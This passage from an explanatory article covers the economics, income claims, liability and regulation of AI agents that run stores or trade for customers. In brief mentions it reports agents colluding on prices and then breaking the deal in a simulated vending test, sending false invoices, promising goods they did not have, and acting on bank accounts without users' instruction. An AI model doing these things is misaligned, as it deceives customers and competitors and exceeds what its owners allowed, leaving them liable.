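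An AI agent can follow instructions perfectly and still lose money if the instructions are bad. Most people who trade individual stocks lose money or do worse than the market, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026). An agent may save them time and stop some impulsive trades, but it also makes frequent trading easier, which adds costs.

### A thousand identical stores

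If one agent can run a profitable store, anyone who rents the same agent can open a similar store. Suppose shoppers buy 12,000 units of a product each month at $30. Each unit costs the store $24, including shipping and marketplace fees, so the profit is $6. Running the agent costs $90 a month. If the stores share the customers equally, each owner earns:

monthly income = (profit per unit × units sold by all stores ÷ number of stores) − cost of the agent

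The table also shows what happens if the stores compete on price until the product sells for $26, assuming the lower price attracts no new shoppers.

| Number of stores | Units sold per store | Monthly income at $30 | Monthly income at $26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | $71,910 | No competitor to force a price cut |
| 10 | 1,200 | $7,110 | $2,310 |
| 100 | 120 | $630 | $150 |
| 1,000 | 12 | $18 loss | $66 loss |

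At $30, owners break even when there are 800 stores, and at $26, when there are about 267. The software works equally well in every row, and a test of the first ten stores would have produced an accurate and impressive income figure.

The company that sells the stores does well in every row. If it charges $30,000 per store, 1,000 sales bring in $30 million. Together, the stores make $72,000 a month, or $864,000 a year, before paying for their agents. At that rate, the owners would need almost 35 years to recover the fees. The AI company collects $90,000 a month, and shoppers may get a lower price.

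In a version of Andon Labs' vending test with several competing machines at one location, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). If the agents had kept to the agreement in a real market, their owners would have earned more but might have faced a price-fixing case.

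The example is too pessimistic for some businesses. Demand can grow when prices fall, and agents with different instructions may choose different products. Someone who starts early can earn good money for a few months before competitors arrive. An owner may also have something that other users of the agent lack, such as an exclusive supplier or a good reputation in one town. A plumber whose agent answers the phone at night may win jobs that would otherwise go to someone else, but most of the profit comes from the plumber's skill and customers, which the software's seller cannot supply.

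### Why sell a machine that makes money?

Honest companies sell profitable equipment all the time, so the common argument that nobody would sell a machine that really made money is too simple. A seller may prefer a steady fee to the uncertain profits of running stores. It may lack capital, since stocking 1,000 stores at $10,000 each would cost $10 million. It may also want to share the risk with others.

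The terms of the offer should fit the reason the seller gives for selling the agent to others. A software company that wants steady fees can charge $90 a month and doesn't need to promise any income. A company that lacks capital can let the buyer pay for the inventory and take its own share from the profits. Neither reason explains a $30,000 fee before the first sale.

Sharing risk is a weaker reason for selling the stores than it sounds, because the sale moves the risk from the company to customers who are far less able to bear it. Suppose each store has a 10% chance of earning $60,000 a year and otherwise earns nothing. A company that owns 100 such stores can expect about $600,000 a year, with moderate variation if their results are independent. A person who buys one store has a 90% chance of earning nothing.

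Restaurant chains do sell franchises that make money. Economists usually explain this partly by the owner's effort, because an owner tends to watch a restaurant more closely than a hired manager does. That explanation doesn't apply when the seller says the AI agent does all the work.

The seller may be offering the store because it is worth less than its price. This is more likely when the upfront fee is high relative to what the seller earns from successful stores.

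### What a case turns on when the software works

Allegations that a seller's AI does not exist should become rarer, because a dishonest seller can now rent a capable agent for less than it costs to fake one. Air AI's product, though allegedly unreliable, already made real phone calls. Regulators will more often have to show that a working agent did not produce the claimed income, and sellers will often defend themselves by citing a test in which the agent produced it.

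A seller can run many tests and choose which one to advertise after seeing the results. Suppose a company runs 100 trading agents with no skill, each with an even chance of making a profit in any month. The chance that at least one of them is profitable six months in a row is about 79%. The company can then delete the other 99 and advertise a perfect record. It can do this with simulated money, so its only cost is running the models. Investigators who see only the winner's records will find nothing false in them, so they also need to know how many agents the company started.

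Complete records for all users expose this problem, and they should be easier to obtain than in older cases. An agent typically leaves a log, and brokers and marketplaces keep records of trades and sales. But a seller can delete logs, and a seller that only rents out software may never see what its customers earned. That seller may have done nothing wrong by not collecting the data, as long as it makes no claim about earnings.

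The product can also change after the sale. Anthropic's shop went from losing money to mostly making it after changes to the model, tools and instructions, and a seller could make its customers' results worse by switching them to a cheaper model. The AI company that supplies the model may also retire the one the seller tested, and buyers would then get different results. Even an unchanged agent may earn less once many more people use it, as in the example of the 1,000 stores.

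### Evidence that would support an income claim

A seller might want to advertise that "users of our agent typically earn $2,000 a month." No US agency has said what counts as a reasonable basis for a claim about an AI agent specifically, but convincing evidence would include at least the following.

- What every customer who started in a stated period kept after all costs, including tokens, whether or not they quit.
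- The median result and the share of customers who lost money, because a few large successes can raise an average.
- The hours of work by the customer and by the seller's staff. A store that needs 20 hours a week from its owner does not provide passive income.
- The model version, tools and instructions, with new results after any important change.
- A written test plan from before the test began, with a list of all other tests the seller ran.
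- A comparison with similar people who did not use the agent, if the seller says the agent caused the income.
- The number of users during the test and the number expected now.

The number of customers also matters. If 8 of 20 customers earned $2,000 a month, the observed share is 40%, but the true share could plausibly be from 19% to 64%. If 80 of 200 did, the range narrows to between 33% and 47%. Neither result would support a claim that customers "typically" earn $2,000 a month, since most earned less.

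Trading claims need much more evidence because luck has a larger effect. A rough rule for how long a test must last is:

years needed = (2 × yearly variation ÷ yearly advantage over the market)²

Suppose an agent really beats the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 20 points from year to year. By the formula, it would take 64 years of results to distinguish that advantage from luck. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, it would take four years. Results can therefore show skill fairly quickly for steady strategies that make many independent trades, but three good months from a volatile crypto bot are almost no evidence of it.

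This standard would rule out most income claims by new companies. These companies can still make a smaller, true claim, such as "three customers have used the agent since August, and one has made $400 after costs." A buyer learns more from that than from an unexplained "$2,000 a month."

### Who answers for what the agent does

A company that uses an agent to sell is probably responsible for what the agent tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a refund for a bereavement fare. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The decision doesn't bind US courts, but the FTC's deception test, which doesn't require intent, leads to a similar result.

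The owner's personal liability is harder to establish, because the owner may truthfully say they didn't know the agent had invented an income figure in a private chat. This excuse weakens after the first complaint, even if the owner never reads the transcripts. Prosecutors could prove criminal intent with written instructions to promise whatever closes the sale, but they would have little evidence of intent if the agent made up the promise without such instructions.

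People who buy a self-running business can also become defendants. If an agent sends false invoices, as Qwen 3.8 did, the invoices come from the owner's business. In Andon's trial, Gemini 4 Neon promised customers things it did not yet have, and the owner of an ordinary store would have had to deliver them or give refunds. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A buyer who wanted passive income may therefore have to supervise the agent closely or accept liability for agreements they have never seen. The supplier may share the blame if it knew about the deception or misrepresented how safe the agent was, but the buyer would have to pursue the supplier.

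When a trading agent loses money, who bears the loss depends on what went wrong. If the customer asked for $200 of Ford stock and the price fell, the customer bears the loss. If the agent bought $2,000 of stock despite a $200 limit, the customer has a much better claim against the broker, depending on their contract. Losses from trades the agent chose under a vague instruction fall between these cases. Roberts calls the legal liability for agents' trading unclear. Robinhood says that hosting an agent is not financial advice, and that following the agent's suggestions is like asking the internet or a friend.

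The comparison with a friend is reasonable when the customer asks a question and then decides what to buy. It is less convincing when the customer tells the agent to find opportunities overnight, because software that Robinhood selected and hosts then chooses what to buy. US brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, so the outcome of a dispute could depend on whether the agent's choice counts as the broker's recommendation.

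Bonk (2026), in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, reports that sources at several banks have described agents acting independently of users' instructions. Federal rules usually limit a customer's loss from an unauthorized electronic transfer to $50 if the customer reports a stolen card or login quickly. This limit generally doesn't cover transfers by a person the customer gave the login to. It is unclear how this exception applies to software, so customers who share a login with an agent could be unprotected.

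### Should the law change?

The FTC's current leadership relies mainly on enforcing existing law. The best argument for this is that deception law concerns what a seller led people to believe, so it applies to an AI agent without a new definition of AI. The FTC has already used it against sellers whose software did something, including Growth Cave. A new rule also takes years to write and could be out of date by the time it is finished. It also wouldn't help the FTC recover money from a seller that has none left. The FTC already had rules it could use against Air AI and still recovered very little.

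Supporters of a general rule on income claims answer that existing law leaves some buyers without refunds. If a company sells a trading agent without promising to provide customers or locations, the Business Opportunity Rule may not apply, and the FTC may have no quick way to recover buyers' money.

In March 2022 the FTC asked for comments on a possible rule against deceptive earnings claims in any industry. In January 2025, in the last days of Lina Khan's leadership, it proposed two narrower measures, one to extend parts of the Business Opportunity Rule to sellers of business coaching and one to restrict earnings claims in multilevel marketing. In a separate notice, it asked whether multilevel marketing needed further rules.

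Andrew Ferguson objected to the business-opportunity proposal largely because of its timing, so he might support a similar rule later. No final rule is known as of early December 2026. The consumer group Truth in Advertising has supported a rule on earnings claims.

The FTC's files could help decide between these two positions by showing how many investigations the agency dropped, or settled without refunds, because no rule covered the seller. Existing law is probably adequate if there were only a handful, but the case for a broader rule is much stronger if many sellers escaped by redesigning their offers.

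A rule on income claims would not protect customers who lose money through an agent if no one promised them a profit. Suppose an agent manages a $10,000 account and makes 20 trades a day of $1,000 each, at a cost of 0.05% per trade. The customer pays $10 a day, or about $2,500 a year, which is 25% of the account. A company that earns more when customers trade more has little reason to make the agent trade less often.

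This is the strongest reason to impose duties on companies that provide such agents. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies should owe users duties like those of doctors and lawyers, because users depend on them and cannot easily monitor them. He was writing about personal data, but the same reasoning applies to an agent with access to someone's savings. In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralize certain conflicts of interest when they use predictive technology with investors, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

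Robinhood's comparison with asking a friend implies that the customer remains in charge and needs no such protection. Brokers could test this with data they already have by comparing customers who use agents with similar customers who do not. They could publish each group's returns after costs, trading frequency, and number of trades that broke the customer's instructions. If agent users did about as well as the others, the case for special duties would be weak. If they traded five times as much and earned less, a warning screen would not be enough protection.

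The objection that new rules burden honest small sellers is an old one. In 2006 the FTC proposed a broad Business Opportunity Rule that would have covered multilevel marketing. It received more than 17,000 comments, mostly from the direct-selling industry and its participants, who objected to the paperwork and the waiting period before a sale. The agency narrowed the proposal in 2008. Direct sellers were right that a fixed cost is hardest on small firms, though they also had an obvious interest in avoiding disclosure. If keeping records takes half an hour per customer each quarter, at $40 an hour, a seller with 50 customers would spend $4,000 a year. A company charging $30,000 per store could easily afford that, but a person who sells 50 templates at $50 each takes in only $2,500 and would have to stop.

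Regulators could measure this burden by surveying small sellers before and after a rule takes effect and counting how many leave the market. The burden should be lighter for sellers who run agents on their customers' behalf, because the software can record sales and costs automatically. A rule could also apply only to sellers who advertise an income, so the person with the $50 templates could avoid it by describing what the templates do without saying what buyers might earn.
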